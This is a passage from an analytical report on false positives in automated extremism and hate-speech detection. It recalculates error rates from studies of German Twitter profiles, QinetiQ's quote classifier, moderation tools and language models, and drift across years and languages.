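Some of the harshest indicators also appear in elected politicians' speeches. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used language models to analyse how speakers in the Hungarian, British and Italian parliaments referred to other political actors. In a sample of the most negative references, 27.8% portrayed the target as illegitimate, an existential threat or otherwise outside acceptable democratic conflict, compared with 3.0% in a sample of moderately negative references. Unity against an existential threat is a level 2 indicator in DMET, so a system built on that matrix would count some parliamentary speeches as evidence of violent extremism.

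### Politicians, campaigners and terrorists

*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, by researchers at the British defence company QinetiQ, is one of the few experiments to include politicians. It appeared online in 2025 but carries a 2020–2021 copyright, so its methods are older than the date suggests. It used 839 Wikiquote quotes from 48 people: Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, British and EU politicians, and Muslim campaigners against violence. The researchers used the politicians to represent the general population and added the campaigners so that the software would not learn to treat all talk of Islam as suspicious.

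The three raters labelled each quote without knowing who had said it. They classed 681 quotes as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. The Universal Sentence Encoder then turned each quote into a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates labelled groups, to tell the categories apart. They tested it by 10-fold cross-validation, which involved splitting the quotes into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part had served as the test.

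The recall figures given earlier, 81% for extremist quotes and 97% for terrorist ones, come from separate tests. For the 81% figure, the researchers removed the terrorist quotes, so the software only had to tell extremist quotes from centrist ones. For the 97% figure, it had to separate terrorist quotes from all the others. It labelled 95% of the others correctly and the remaining 5%, about 41 quotes, wrongly as terrorist. It correctly identified 27 terrorist quotes.

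The software did worse when it had to choose among all three categories. It still recognised 97% of terrorist quotes, but it got only 47% of extremist quotes right and labelled another 43% terrorist. It got 76% of centrist quotes right and labelled the rest, about 163, extremist or terrorist, which is slightly more than the number of actual extremist and terrorist quotes in the dataset.

The paper does not name the politicians or campaigners whose quotes the software mistook for extremism, or report errors separately for each group. It does give the proportions of centrist, extremist and terrorist statements that each type of speaker made, which imply that extremists and terrorists, including Osama bin Laden, made roughly 120 of the 681 centrist quotes. If the software wrongly flagged all of those, the other 40 or so mistakes were quotes from politicians and campaigners, about 7% of their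 centrist quotes. If it flagged none of them, the figure is about 29%. Either rate would be far too high for use on the public.

Even these rates may make the software look better than it is, because the same speakers probably appeared in both training and testing. The researchers divided the data by quote, and the paper does not mention keeping each speaker's quotes together. Its proportions imply 39 centrists, four extremists and five terrorists, and the centrists made hardly any extremist statements. Nearly all 130 extremist quotes must therefore come from nine people, about 14 each. If the quotes were divided at random, the software would almost always have trained on some of a speaker's quotes before being tested on others. It could then succeed by recognising a speaker's favourite subjects, which would not help it classify someone new. The researchers also reported results only for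 the best settings they tried.

The subjects of the quotes point to the same weakness. The most distinctive words in the centrist quotes mostly concerned British politics. Those in the extremist quotes included swearing, religious terms and references to American politics, because the dataset contained right-wing American extremists but no American politicians. An ordinary member of the US Congress who talks about God and Washington might look more like the extremists than the centrists. The sentence vectors capture more than single words, but they also reflect what a sentence is about.

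QinetiQ's researchers proposed using the software to track people over time and alert analysts when somebody seemed to be heading for terrorism. The tracker treats each statement as a noisy measurement of a person's state of mind. It takes into account how often each type of person makes each type of statement, which in this dataset was as follows:

| Type of statement | Centrists | Extremists | Terrorists |
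|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | 99.3% | 58.4% | 22.0% |
| Extremist | 0.7% | 40.9% | 53.2% |
| Terrorist | 0% | 0.7% | 24.8% |

Extremist statements are about 68 times as common among the extremists and terrorists combined as among the centrists. Nearly a fifth of the speakers in this dataset are extremists or terrorists, so the chance that a given extremist statement came from one of them is about 94%. If only one person in 1,000 were an extremist or terrorist, the chance would be about 6%. The tracker would have to use the proportions of the population it was monitoring. Politicians on Wikiquote may also be more careful than angry voters online.

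### German Twitter profiles

Two older German studies tested software on people near the boundary between extremist and mainstream politics. Both started with 37 expert-labelled Twitter profiles from the state of Thuringia. Twenty belonged to right-wing extremist organisations and leaders, and 17 to politicians from governing parties and to associations working on single issues such as nature conservation. The test set was 100 randomly chosen followers of these accounts. This was closer to real use than comparing known extremists with random users, because not all followers of extremists support them.

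In *Identifying Right-Wing Extremism in German Twitter Profiles*, Hartung, Klinger and colleagues first trained a support vector machine on everything each profile had posted. In cross-validation on the 37 starting profiles, it had 87% precision and 100% recall. On the 100 followers, recall was still 95%, but precision fell to 25%. One of the researchers had judged 19 of the followers to be right-wing extremists, and the software found 18 of them but wrongly flagged about 54 of the other 81. The researchers presented it as an aid that would spare human analysts from reviewing about a quarter of the profiles.

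For their second attempt, Hartung, Klinger and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking Right-Wing Extremist Social Media Profiles*, replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a ranking. It represents each profile as a vector, based mainly on the words its owner uses, and finds the labelled profiles of each kind that most resemble it. It then averages the vectors of each set of neighbours and compares them with the profile:

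score = similarity to non-extremist neighbours − similarity to extremist neighbours

Similarity is cosine similarity, as in the 11-trait model. A profile with a similarity of 0.30 to its non-extremist neighbours and 0.35 to its extremist ones would score −0.05. Any profile that scores below zero counts as extremist.

The best version compared each profile with four non-extremist neighbours and five extremist ones. It found 15 of the 19 extremists and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 81 others, or 15%. With one neighbour of each kind, the method found 12 extremists and wrongly flagged about 15 other people. The best version was more accurate when it had more text. Among the 62 followers who had posted at least 100 tweets, it found 11 of 13 extremists and wrongly flagged about three of the other 49. The researchers tried out settings on the same profiles they used for testing, so the best result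 looks better than it would on new profiles.

Ordinary political opposition could raise a profile's extremism score. The phrases that counted towards extremism included "against mass immigration", "against Merkel", "our politicians" and "our flag", and the first two were common positions among law-abiding conservatives in 2016. The first classifier also gave weight to the words for "asylum" and "demonstration" and to the names of two mainstream news outlets, apparently because extremists mentioned the outlets in order to attack them. The examples of normal politics came from governing parties and associations, so they included little lawful speech from the government's critics on the right.

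Hartung and colleagues noted that some right-wing extremist attitudes, such as xenophobia, were widespread in Germany, and that the label should apply only to people who hold most or all of the attitudes that make up right-wing extremism. They therefore judged whole profiles, since one tweet cannot show a whole set of attitudes.

Hartung and colleagues also tried the ranking on five profiles linked to the New Right, which the experts had been unable to agree how to label. All five scored within 0.05 of zero, as the researchers had expected. One belonged to a prominent politician from a New Right party. The first classifier labelled the politician extremist, but the ranking placed the profile slightly on the non-extremist side. The profile had enough individual features typical of extremists to be classified as one, but as a whole it resembled those of ordinary politicians. The researchers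 thought this fitted the party's way of communicating. Because the experts had not agreed on a label, there is no way to tell which result was wrong.

### Different models, different answers

Language models depend less on a small local sample, but they disagree with each other. Under the British definition in *Beyond the pale*, Llama 3.3 flagged 587 of the 200,000 documents, Qwen 2.5 519, Qwen 3.5 315 and Gemma 4 195. After GPT-4o mini rechecked the results, the range narrowed to between 150 and 225, so much of the disagreement was over documents that GPT-4o mini cleared.

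The choice of definition could matter as much as the choice of model. Berger's definition centres on hostility between an in-group and an out-group, which makes it easy to apply to heated partisan argument. Llama 3.3 flagged more than twice as many documents under it as under the British definition. Only two of the ten texts that the specialist read for Berger's definition were extremist. Three of the four political discussions that the specialist couldn't classify came under Schmid's definition, which refers to what the moderate mainstream finds acceptable. A model applying that definition has to guess what counts as mainstream in each place.

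*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on artificial text, including moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google and four general chat models. The text consisted of more than 1.3 million sentences, built by inserting the names of 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, into templates. Hostile sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.943 on Mistral's moderation tool and 0.417 on OpenAI's. For the same sentences about Christians, the average scores ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

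Some of that gap comes from a difference in scale. Mistral's tool flags a sentence at a score of about 0.63 and OpenAI's at about 0.40, so the same score means different things on each. But OpenAI's tool also gave a much higher average score to hostile sentences about Christians (0.814) than to the same sentences about woke people, and that difference has to come from the group named. Many hate speech policies protect political identity less than religion, so the difference may be deliberate.

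The benign sentences are more relevant to misflagging. Five of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation tool and Google's averaged about 0.1. Scores differed most for praise of groups with a bad reputation. Positive sentences about "alt-right members", for example, averaged 0.957 on Mistral's tool and 0.000 on GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes treat a high score for a positive sentence as a false positive, which makes sense for hate speech. Whether it is one for extremism depends on the policy, since platforms such as Meta also remove support for designated groups, including praise for the Ku Klux Klan that doesn't count as hate speech.

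The chat models in that test are now several generations old, but newer work still finds uneven treatment. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on sentences that differed only in the group named. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model stopped treating immigrants as a protected group when the prompt contained a definition of hate speech that didn't list them. These errors are missed hate speech, so they don't show that the models flag innocent people.

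The prompt can also give a model a political slant. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a 62-question political test in the role of each of 200,000 invented people. They then had each model judge harmful content in its 400 most politically extreme roles. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 flagged 36.7% of 10,000 statements as hate speech when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless statements in the first role and about 20% in the second, while its accuracy differed by only one point.

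Civelli and colleagues also tested the models on 688 Reddit statements attacking political groups such as conservatives and communists. The models, especially the larger ones, tended to be more sensitive to attacks on their assigned side. The dataset labeled all 688 statements hateful, so this experiment measured uneven protection and could not produce a false positive. The roles were chosen for being extreme, so a normal moderation prompt would probably have a smaller effect.

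### Flagged more often or flagged wrongly

Flagging one side more shows that moderation is biased only if both sides break the rules equally often. Suppose supporters of two parties each write 100,000 posts, and software finds 90% of the posts that break a rule. Party B's supporters break the rule in 1,000 posts, and the software wrongly flags 1% of their other posts. The first two rows of the table show different ways party A could receive more flags.

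| Case | Posts that break the rule | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters break the rule more | 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| The software is harsher on A | 1,000 | 1.9% | 900 | 1,881 | 2,781 |
| Party B, in either case | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |

Party A receives about 47% more flags than party B in both cases, but the software treats party A's innocent supporters unfairly in only one. Counting flags or suspensions is not enough to tell the cases apart, so a tester has to compare the two parties' false positive rates on posts that don't break the rule.

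Mosleh, Yang and colleagues examined how differences in sharing misinformation can lead to unequal sanctions in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, restate the argument that if one party's supporters share more false content, even a politically neutral rule will penalise them more. They also address the objection that earlier studies mostly relied on fact-checkers, journalists and academics to decide what was false, and that if those people lean left, the difference might lie in their judgements.

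Renault and colleagues studied Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to posts. A note counts as helpful only if raters who usually disagree both support it. Of 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% concerned posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 that raters found helpful, the share was 70%, or 2.3 times as many as for Democrats. If the gap had come from left-leaning users targeting Republicans, the requirement for cross-party agreement should have reduced it, but it grew. A random sample of posts also suggested that Democrats posted more on X than Republicans, so the gap did not come from Republicans being more numerous.

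This is good evidence that biased fact-checkers do not explain the whole difference, but it applies only partly to extremism. Raters from both parties can check whether a quotation is genuine or a statistic is correct, but they have no comparable fact to check when they disagree about whether a slogan is extremist. Requiring cross-party agreement would also keep any extreme idea that one party had adopted from being labeled extremist. Defining extremism by distance from the mainstream has the same weakness.

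The rule or its labels may also be slanted, and an accuracy test won't reveal this, as with DMET's table of groups. *Psychological and Personality Profiles of Political Extremists* (2017), a study of Twitter accounts, included the Democratic Socialists of America and Kshama Sawant, then a Seattle city councillor, in its list of left-wing extremist groups. Its right-wing list included the National Right to Life Committee, a mainstream anti-abortion organisation. Both lists have entries that don't belong there, so balancing the left and right doesn't ensure that the labels are accurate.

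### The evidence for "often"

Only a few experiments allow an estimate of how often software mistakes non-extremist material for extremism. The rows below come from the studies described in this section and the previous one. Some figures are approximate because they were calculated from published precision and recall.

| Test | Non-extremist items | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
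| Hartung and colleagues, first classifier | 81 Twitter followers | 54 | 67% |
| Hartung and colleagues, best ranking | 81 Twitter followers | 12 | 15% |
| *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, three-way test | 681 quotes | 163 | 24% |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, far-right search terms | 41 tweets | 10 | 24% |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, far-left search terms | 34 tweets | 0 | 0% |
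| *Beyond the pale*, Gemma 4 with GPT-4o mini | almost 200,000 documents | 145 | 0.07% |

The last figure is hundreds of times lower than most of the others, mainly because the samples differ. The first two rows describe people who followed political accounts in one German state, some of them run by extremists. Dong and colleagues collected tweets by searching for slurs and political slogans, so even the harmless tweets in their sample were unusually similar to extremist ones. The documents in the last row came from the whole web, and most of them presumably had nothing to do with politics.

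Mainstream political speech must lie somewhere between these extremes. Of the 30 flagged documents that the specialist read for *Beyond the pale*, eight were partisan, violent or political but not, in the specialist's judgement, extremist. If those eight are typical, about 58 of the 217 documents that Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini both flagged were of this kind. If one web document in twenty is about politics, which is only a guess, the software would have wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the political documents. At that rate, a platform with ten million political posts a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them daily.

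The experiments are good evidence that mainstream speech makes up a sizeable share of what these systems flag, but much weaker evidence that the systems flag a large share of mainstream speech. None of them tested the software that a platform actually uses on a random sample of posts by elected politicians or party members, labelled by people from different parties.

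## Tests across years, countries and languages

Most of the laboratory experiments used training and test text from the same period and place, so they provide little evidence about context drift. Researchers measure drift by training a classifier on text from one period or place and testing it on text from another.

Most tests of classifiers across years, countries and languages concern hate speech. Hate speech and extremism classifiers share methods and indicators, such as derogation and dehumanisation, so they probably go out of date in similar ways. The error rates of hate speech classifiers don't apply to extremism classifiers, because a voter can write a hateful post without being an extremist, and because hateful posts are overrepresented in the tests. They made up between 9% and 50% of the samples below for which the share can be calculated, far more than the share of extremist posts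 on any platform.

### Older training data, newer posts

Researchers usually test classifiers with a random split, which shuffles all the posts before dividing them into training and test sets. Posts about the same news story can then appear in both sets. A chronological split trains the classifier on the oldest posts and tests it on the newest, much as a live system has to classify posts written after its training data. The gap between the two scores is an estimate of how much performance the classifier loses through drift.

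In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared the two splits on five collections of posts in four languages. For the chronological split, they sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately by date, trained on the oldest 70% of each and tested on the newest 15%. Both splits therefore had the same share of abusive posts, so a change in that share can't explain the results.

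RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a macro-F1 16.9 points lower with the chronological split on English tweets about race and gender that covered 33 months. The drop was only 0.5 points on English tweets from a single ten-day period. But it was also only 0.7 points on Chinese posts that covered eight years, so the length of time doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the Chinese posts changed less because they dealt only with sexism.

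Macro-F1 doesn't show whether the software missed more abuse or flagged more harmless posts, but the other published scores do. Macro-averaged recall is the plain average of R, the share of abusive posts that the software finds, and S, the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone. Accuracy combines the same two numbers in proportion to how common each kind of post is. About 31.7% of the tweets about race and gender were abusive, which gives two equations for the chronological test:

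(R + S) / 2 = 65.2%

0.317 × R + 0.683 × S = 76.8%

The solution is R of about 34% and S of about 97%, so the false positive rate was about 3%. The table shows the same calculation for all five collections, using the share of abusive posts that fits the published precision scores. The results are approximate because the scores are averages over five runs.

| Collection | Time covered | Recall, random split | Recall, newest posts | False positive rate, random split | False positive rate, newest posts |
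|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, racism and sexism | 33 months | 74% | 34% | 9% | 3% |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 75% | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 55% | 42% | 10% | 3% |
| Italian, hate speech about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 50% | 32% | 5% | 5% |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 64% | 75% | 10% | 19% |

In four of the five collections, software trained on old data missed more abuse without flagging more harmless posts. In the Chinese collection, it found more sexism but wrongly flagged almost twice as many harmless comments. That collection had one of the smallest drops in macro-F1, so a platform that monitored only that score would hardly have noticed the change.

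Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general chat model they had not trained on any of these posts. It scored 7.2 points higher on the newest tweets about race and gender than on the random sample, so the newest tweets were not inherently harder. The trained classifiers probably did badly on them because they had learnt the topics of an earlier period.

These results are mildly reassuring about mainstream speech, but they mostly measure a different kind of drift. In the earlier example of a politician who adopts an extremist phrase, the software still recognised the phrase and began to flag ordinary supporters. In most of these collections, people seem to have switched to abuse that the software didn't recognise. None of the five collections was chosen to cover a period when a fringe expression became popular.

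### When hateful posts become rarer

Florio, Basile and colleagues studied drift in *Time of Your Hate* (2020) because the Italian website Contro l'odio ("Against Hate"), which has mapped hate speech against immigrants since 2018, used a classifier trained on 2017 data. They trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019.

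AlBERTo's precision fell from 60% in the first month to 22% in the last, while its recall rose from 54% to 71%. The published scores and class sizes give the approximate numbers of tweets:

| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in the sample | 647 | 172 |
| Tweets flagged | 577 | 558 |
| Correctly flagged | 346 | 122 |
| Wrongly flagged | 231 | 436 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 24% |

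AlBERTo flagged almost as many tweets in February as in September, although the February sample contained about a quarter as many hateful ones. Florio and colleagues attribute the fall in precision largely to changes in language, and mention the smaller share of hateful tweets as an additional factor. The smaller share appears to have mattered more, since precision would still have fallen to about 23% in February if AlBERTo had kept its September recall and false positive rate.

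The false positive rate did get worse. It is the more relevant figure for mainstream speech because the tweets were about migrants, Muslims and Roma, a central subject of Italian politics. After September, AlBERTo wrongly flagged between a fifth and just over a quarter of the harmless tweets. The simpler type of classifier that the website used wrongly flagged about 30% in September and 35% in February.

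Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the annotators' labels. The same people labelled every month's data, but the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years, and Florio and colleagues suspect that this made the later labels inconsistent. If the annotators overlooked new forms of hate, some of the 436 flags counted as wrong were correct.

Training AlBERTo only on the month before each test produced the opposite error. In the February test, the model found just 34% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

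### Twenty models on six years of Reddit

A more recent and much larger comparison has the same problem of a changing mix. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. They asked the models to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic", and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for hateful and non-hateful posts in each year.

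GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. On non-hateful posts it was 0.74 in both years. Most other models also scored lower on hateful posts over time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely on older meanings and miss newer ones, as with "gammon", which used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult.

That would mean the models missed more hate, but F1 on hateful posts also falls when hateful posts become rarer, because precision falls. The paper gives no yearly totals, but the share of hateful posts in each year can be estimated from one model's scores. FLAN-T5-small, a small model from Google, labelled practically every post non-hateful. Its recall on non-hateful posts was therefore nearly 100% and its precision was roughly their share of the sample, so that share can be calculated from its F1. By this calculation,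 about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 29% in 2022.

Because the mix is known, each model's recall and false positive rate can be calculated from its two F1 scores. The table gives both for GPT-4o, FLAN-T5-large and mT0-large, the model Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o: recall | 81% | 81% |
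| GPT-4o: false positive rate | 31% | 36% |
| mT0-large: F1 on hateful posts | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| mT0-large: recall | 49% | 49% |
| mT0-large: false positive rate | 44% | 44% |
| FLAN-T5-large: F1 on hateful posts | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| FLAN-T5-large: recall | 79% | 70% |
| FLAN-T5-large: false positive rate | 41% | 45% |

GPT-4o apparently found the same share of the hateful posts in both years. Even if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.63 because the mix of hateful and other posts changed. That change accounts for all of mT0-large's decline. FLAN-T5-large did get worse, both missing more hateful posts and wrongly flagging more of the others.

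The rise in GPT-4o's false positive rate is the only sign that it became harsher on harmless posts, and it is weak evidence. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, roughly 60 of them harmless, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. A rate above 30% is very high in any year, but the prompt probably explains some of it. The prompt asked whether posts were toxic, while the annotators had judged whether they were hateful, so GPT-4o could be marked wrong for flagging a post that was rude enough to be toxic but not hateful.

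The design also differs from a chronological split because GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than every post in the test. The experiment therefore compares one model's performance on different years, and can't show how well a model performs on text written after its training.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also conclude that good scores on established hate speech benchmarks don't predict good scores on the Reddit posts. They ranked the 20 models on each of four benchmarks and compared each ranking with the Reddit ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The four correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28, but all the 90% confidence intervals include zero, and the interval for the strongest correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.11. With only 20 models, the results are compatible with no relationship or even a weak positive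 one. The benchmark rankings didn't match each other closely either, with an average correlation of 0.36 and intervals that included zero for four of the six pairs.

The Reddit posts are from Singapore and the benchmarks aren't, so even a reliable mismatch in the models' rankings could be due to place rather than the passage of time.

### Political language over time

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) ran a cleaner test of political language in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*. They trained BERT to predict which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from: r/the_donald, for supporters of Donald Trump; r/chapotraphouse, on the left; and forums for conservatives, libertarians and general political discussion. Reddit closed the first two in June 2020 for hosting content that promoted hate and violence, so the task resembles separating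 fringe from mainstream politics. Every forum supplied the same number of comments each month, which kept the mix of forums constant.

The researchers trained a separate model on 20,000 comments from each of 36 months and compared each one with a control model trained on the same amount of data spread over all 36. A model tested on its own month scored 5% higher than the control on average, or about two points of macro-F1. The advantage disappeared on months further from the training month. The April 2017 model, for example, did 6.8% better than the control on that month and 8.3% worse on December 2019.

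Political language drifts measurably but modestly within three years. A bigger obstacle is that even the models trained on the right month had a macro-F1 of only about 45, compared with 20 for guessing. One comment is usually too little to tell a supporter of a banned forum from an ordinary conservative. The published scores don't show which forums the models confused, so we can't tell whether old models were more likely to mistake conservatives for members of r/the_donald.

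Röttger and Pierrehumbert also gave BERT extra training on news comments from particular months, which made it better at predicting names in the political comments. In September 2018, for instance, 107 of the 5,000 test comments named Brett Kavanaugh, who was about to join the US Supreme Court. But the extra training hardly improved BERT's guesses about which forum a comment came from, because about two thirds of the word fragments involved appeared in more than one forum. When Trump dismissed his secretary of state, one user in the general politics forum expressed sympathy for the secretary and one in r/the_donald insulted him. Both used his name, so their opinions of him were more useful evidence than the name.

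Software can also misclassify text older than its training data, which matters when a platform reviews an account's history. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022 and had three native speakers label each one. Politics was the target of 76% of the hateful tweets. The definition of hate included hostility towards political groups, so it covered a tweet that called Trump and similar figures beasts.

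A classifier trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on tweets from 2021 and 57.9 on tweets from 2013. Its precision fell from 93% to 65% and its recall from 89% to 52%, so about a third of the 2013 tweets it flagged as hateful were not, and it missed nearly half of those that were.

Drift seems to explain only a small part of this drop. A model trained on all ten years scored only 64.0 on 2013, about six points better than the classifier with no training on that period. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 59.9 on 2013 and 90.6 on 2022. The early tweets were evidently harder for every model. Bokaei and colleagues found that these tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly because of names. Hateful tweets were also rarer, at roughly 18% of the 2013 sample compared with almost half at the peak. Each year's test had only about 200 tweets.

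The models also made different mistakes. The one trained on all ten years rarely recognised implied hate, with an F1 below 5 on such tweets. GPT-5 missed less of it but flagged more harmless metaphors, so it would be more likely to wrongly flag a politician who says that an opponent is bleeding the country dry.

### New words and new meanings

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences that differ in a single expression. One sentence in each pair has an established word, and the other has an expression that became common between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". Both sentences mean the same thing, so a model should give them the same label.

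Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-3.5 did so on 14.9% and GPT-4o on 9.4%, or about 32 pairs. Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity, did so on only 2.9% and had the highest F1 on the sentences. But a low rate can also come from giving the same answer to almost everything, which is why several models never changed their label.

The results show that wording alone can change a model's decision. They don't show whether decisions changed more often from harmless to toxic or the reverse, because the researchers counted both together. The researchers also didn't measure how often decisions changed when one familiar word replaced another. Language models can be sensitive to any rewording, so some of the changes might have little to do with the words being new.

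Old words with new meanings are a more serious risk for mainstream speech because people still use them in the old sense. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a lexicon of such words drawn from American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Its 19 words, including "snowflake", "curry", "scab" and "ratchet", have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones.

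The researchers began with 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive words and used frequency limits and dictionary definitions to reduce them to 2,503. They then gave a language model each word's definitions without the word itself, and kept the 522 words that it classified as having both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. Next, they had two versions of Google's Gemini 3 judge these words, first as an early twentieth-century linguist and then as a modern one. A word passed if it was judged offensive in one role but not in the other.

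This last step was unstable. Separate runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their results, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers combined ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four of them by hand. The final list is plausible, but another set of runs could have produced a different one.

All 19 words moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed insults and no large collection of labelled hate speech exists from before the internet. The lexicon therefore omits slurs reclaimed by the people they target and old insults that have become harmless. Software with outdated weights would wrongly flag both.

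The lexicon also lacks the figures that a moderator would need to decide how much weight to give a word. The researchers counted 10,836 uses of "snowflake" in the newspapers and 1,923 in the posts, but not how many were insults. About 50 million of the modern posts came from extremist forums, so the counts can't show how the rest of the public uses the word or how well it identifies extremists.

Franzese and colleagues suggest using sentences about food and weather to check whether a system wrongly flags "curry" or "snowflake", but they did not test any moderation software. That would be a good minimum test, though a modern model should pass it easily. A partisan who calls opponents snowflakes is a harder case, because the word is an insult but the writer still isn't an extremist.

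### Other places, languages and movements

Using software in a new country raises the same problems as using it in a later year, but there is less evidence about how well it works. Jin and colleagues studied five collections, but they trained a new model for each language and never applied a model to a language it wasn't trained on, so their results don't show how well models transfer.

The Singaporean posts in *Hatevolution* allow a rough test of moving a classifier to another country. Some of the 20 models were versions of RoBERTa trained on examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. The fourth version had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on a benchmark of such examples but averaged only 0.59 on the Singaporean posts. This comparison mixes two differences, because the benchmark's examples were artificial as well as foreign to Singapore. On the posts from 2022, the fourth version found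 about 30% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. Perspective found 34% and wrongly flagged 8%. Both tools wrongly flagged too many posts for unsupervised use.

One response is to build a classifier locally. *LionGuard* (2024) describes one for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Its developers collected 8.9 million comments from local forums and found that only a small minority were unsafe, partly because moderators had already removed the worst. They used 138,000 comments for training. Half were chosen at random from the less risky part of the collection, and half came from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. Unlike single comments picked for matching a slur, whole threads also include calmer replies about the same subject. If the labels separate the abusive comments from the calmer ones, the software may learn that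 the subject alone isn't evidence of abuse.

Comparing languages fairly is difficult even within one country. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) reports that, among 31 million comments and other items from Singapore in 2025, the Chinese and Malay ones came almost entirely from Facebook, while those from Reddit and YouTube were mostly in English. If software flagged more Malay than English comments in that collection, the reason could be the language, the people who use Facebook or the pages where they comment. A fair test would compare false positive rates for the two languages on the same pages.

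For extremist material itself, the closest thing to a test by period and region is *Decoding Hate*, a 2020 report by Alrhmoun, Maher and Winter for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, the research arm of GIFCT. The researchers used software to sort an archive of 6,290 Islamic State items, such as photo reports, videos and magazines, by the words in their titles. They linked 803 common words to 22 themes, nine about war and thirteen about civilian life. Of these words, 232 belonged to only one theme, and any of them decided the label, which settled many ambiguous titles. The software assigned a single theme to 4,848 items and matched the researchers' own coding 91% of the time.

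Civilian life accounted for about 49% of the themed items in Islamic State's propaganda in 2015 but 7% in 2019. While the group governed territory, it published pictures of markets, school exams and sewer repairs to persuade people to move there. After it lost the territory, its propaganda concentrated on war. Its ideology had changed much less than its subject matter, so software trained to recognise the group from its 2015 titles would have looked for the wrong subjects in 2019.

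Old training data could also cause false positives. Words such as "markets" and "schools" were common in Islamic State's titles in 2015, but they are also common in local news. A classifier trained with little ordinary Arabic news for comparison could treat them as signs of extremism. Alrhmoun and colleagues did not test this, because their archive contains only Islamic State material and their aim was to decide which items human reviewers should see first. They therefore report no false positive rate.

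In its regional analysis, 42.6% of the items with an identifiable regional media office came from Syria, 39.6% from Iraq and 7.9% from Egypt. The researchers did not compare the software's accuracy between these places. They noted that Egypt was overrepresented, probably because whoever built the archive was more interested in Egyptian material or found it easier to get. A classifier trained on the archive would reflect that person's choices.

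Classifiers may transfer less well between movements than between years. BERT largely failed to transfer between far-left and far-right tweets in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, and the extra training in *IYKYK* carried over only a little between ideologies. Neither experiment reported separate false positive rates for the movement new to the classifier. A platform that extended a jihadism classifier to separatists or the far left would therefore first have to measure how often it misflags lawful supporters of those causes.

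## Evidence from inside the platforms

Vice's *Why Won't Twitter Treat White Supremacy Like ISIS?* describes a Twitter staff meeting on 22 March 2019 at which an employee asked why the company had largely removed Islamic State propaganda but not white supremacist content. An executive answered that Twitter follows the law. A colleague who worked on machine learning added that every filter involves a trade-off. Aggressive enforcement against Islamic State also catches innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and he thought society accepted that.

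In separate conversations that Motherboard verified, the same man said that if Twitter used software this aggressive against white supremacists, it could also flag Republican politicians. He didn't think society would accept banning them. Twitter told Motherboard that his account was not an accurate description of its policies or enforcement "on any level".

### The trade-off at Twitter

The employee was making a claim about politics as well as one about software. A platform that weighs both kinds of error should suspend an account when

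p × H > (1 − p) × W,

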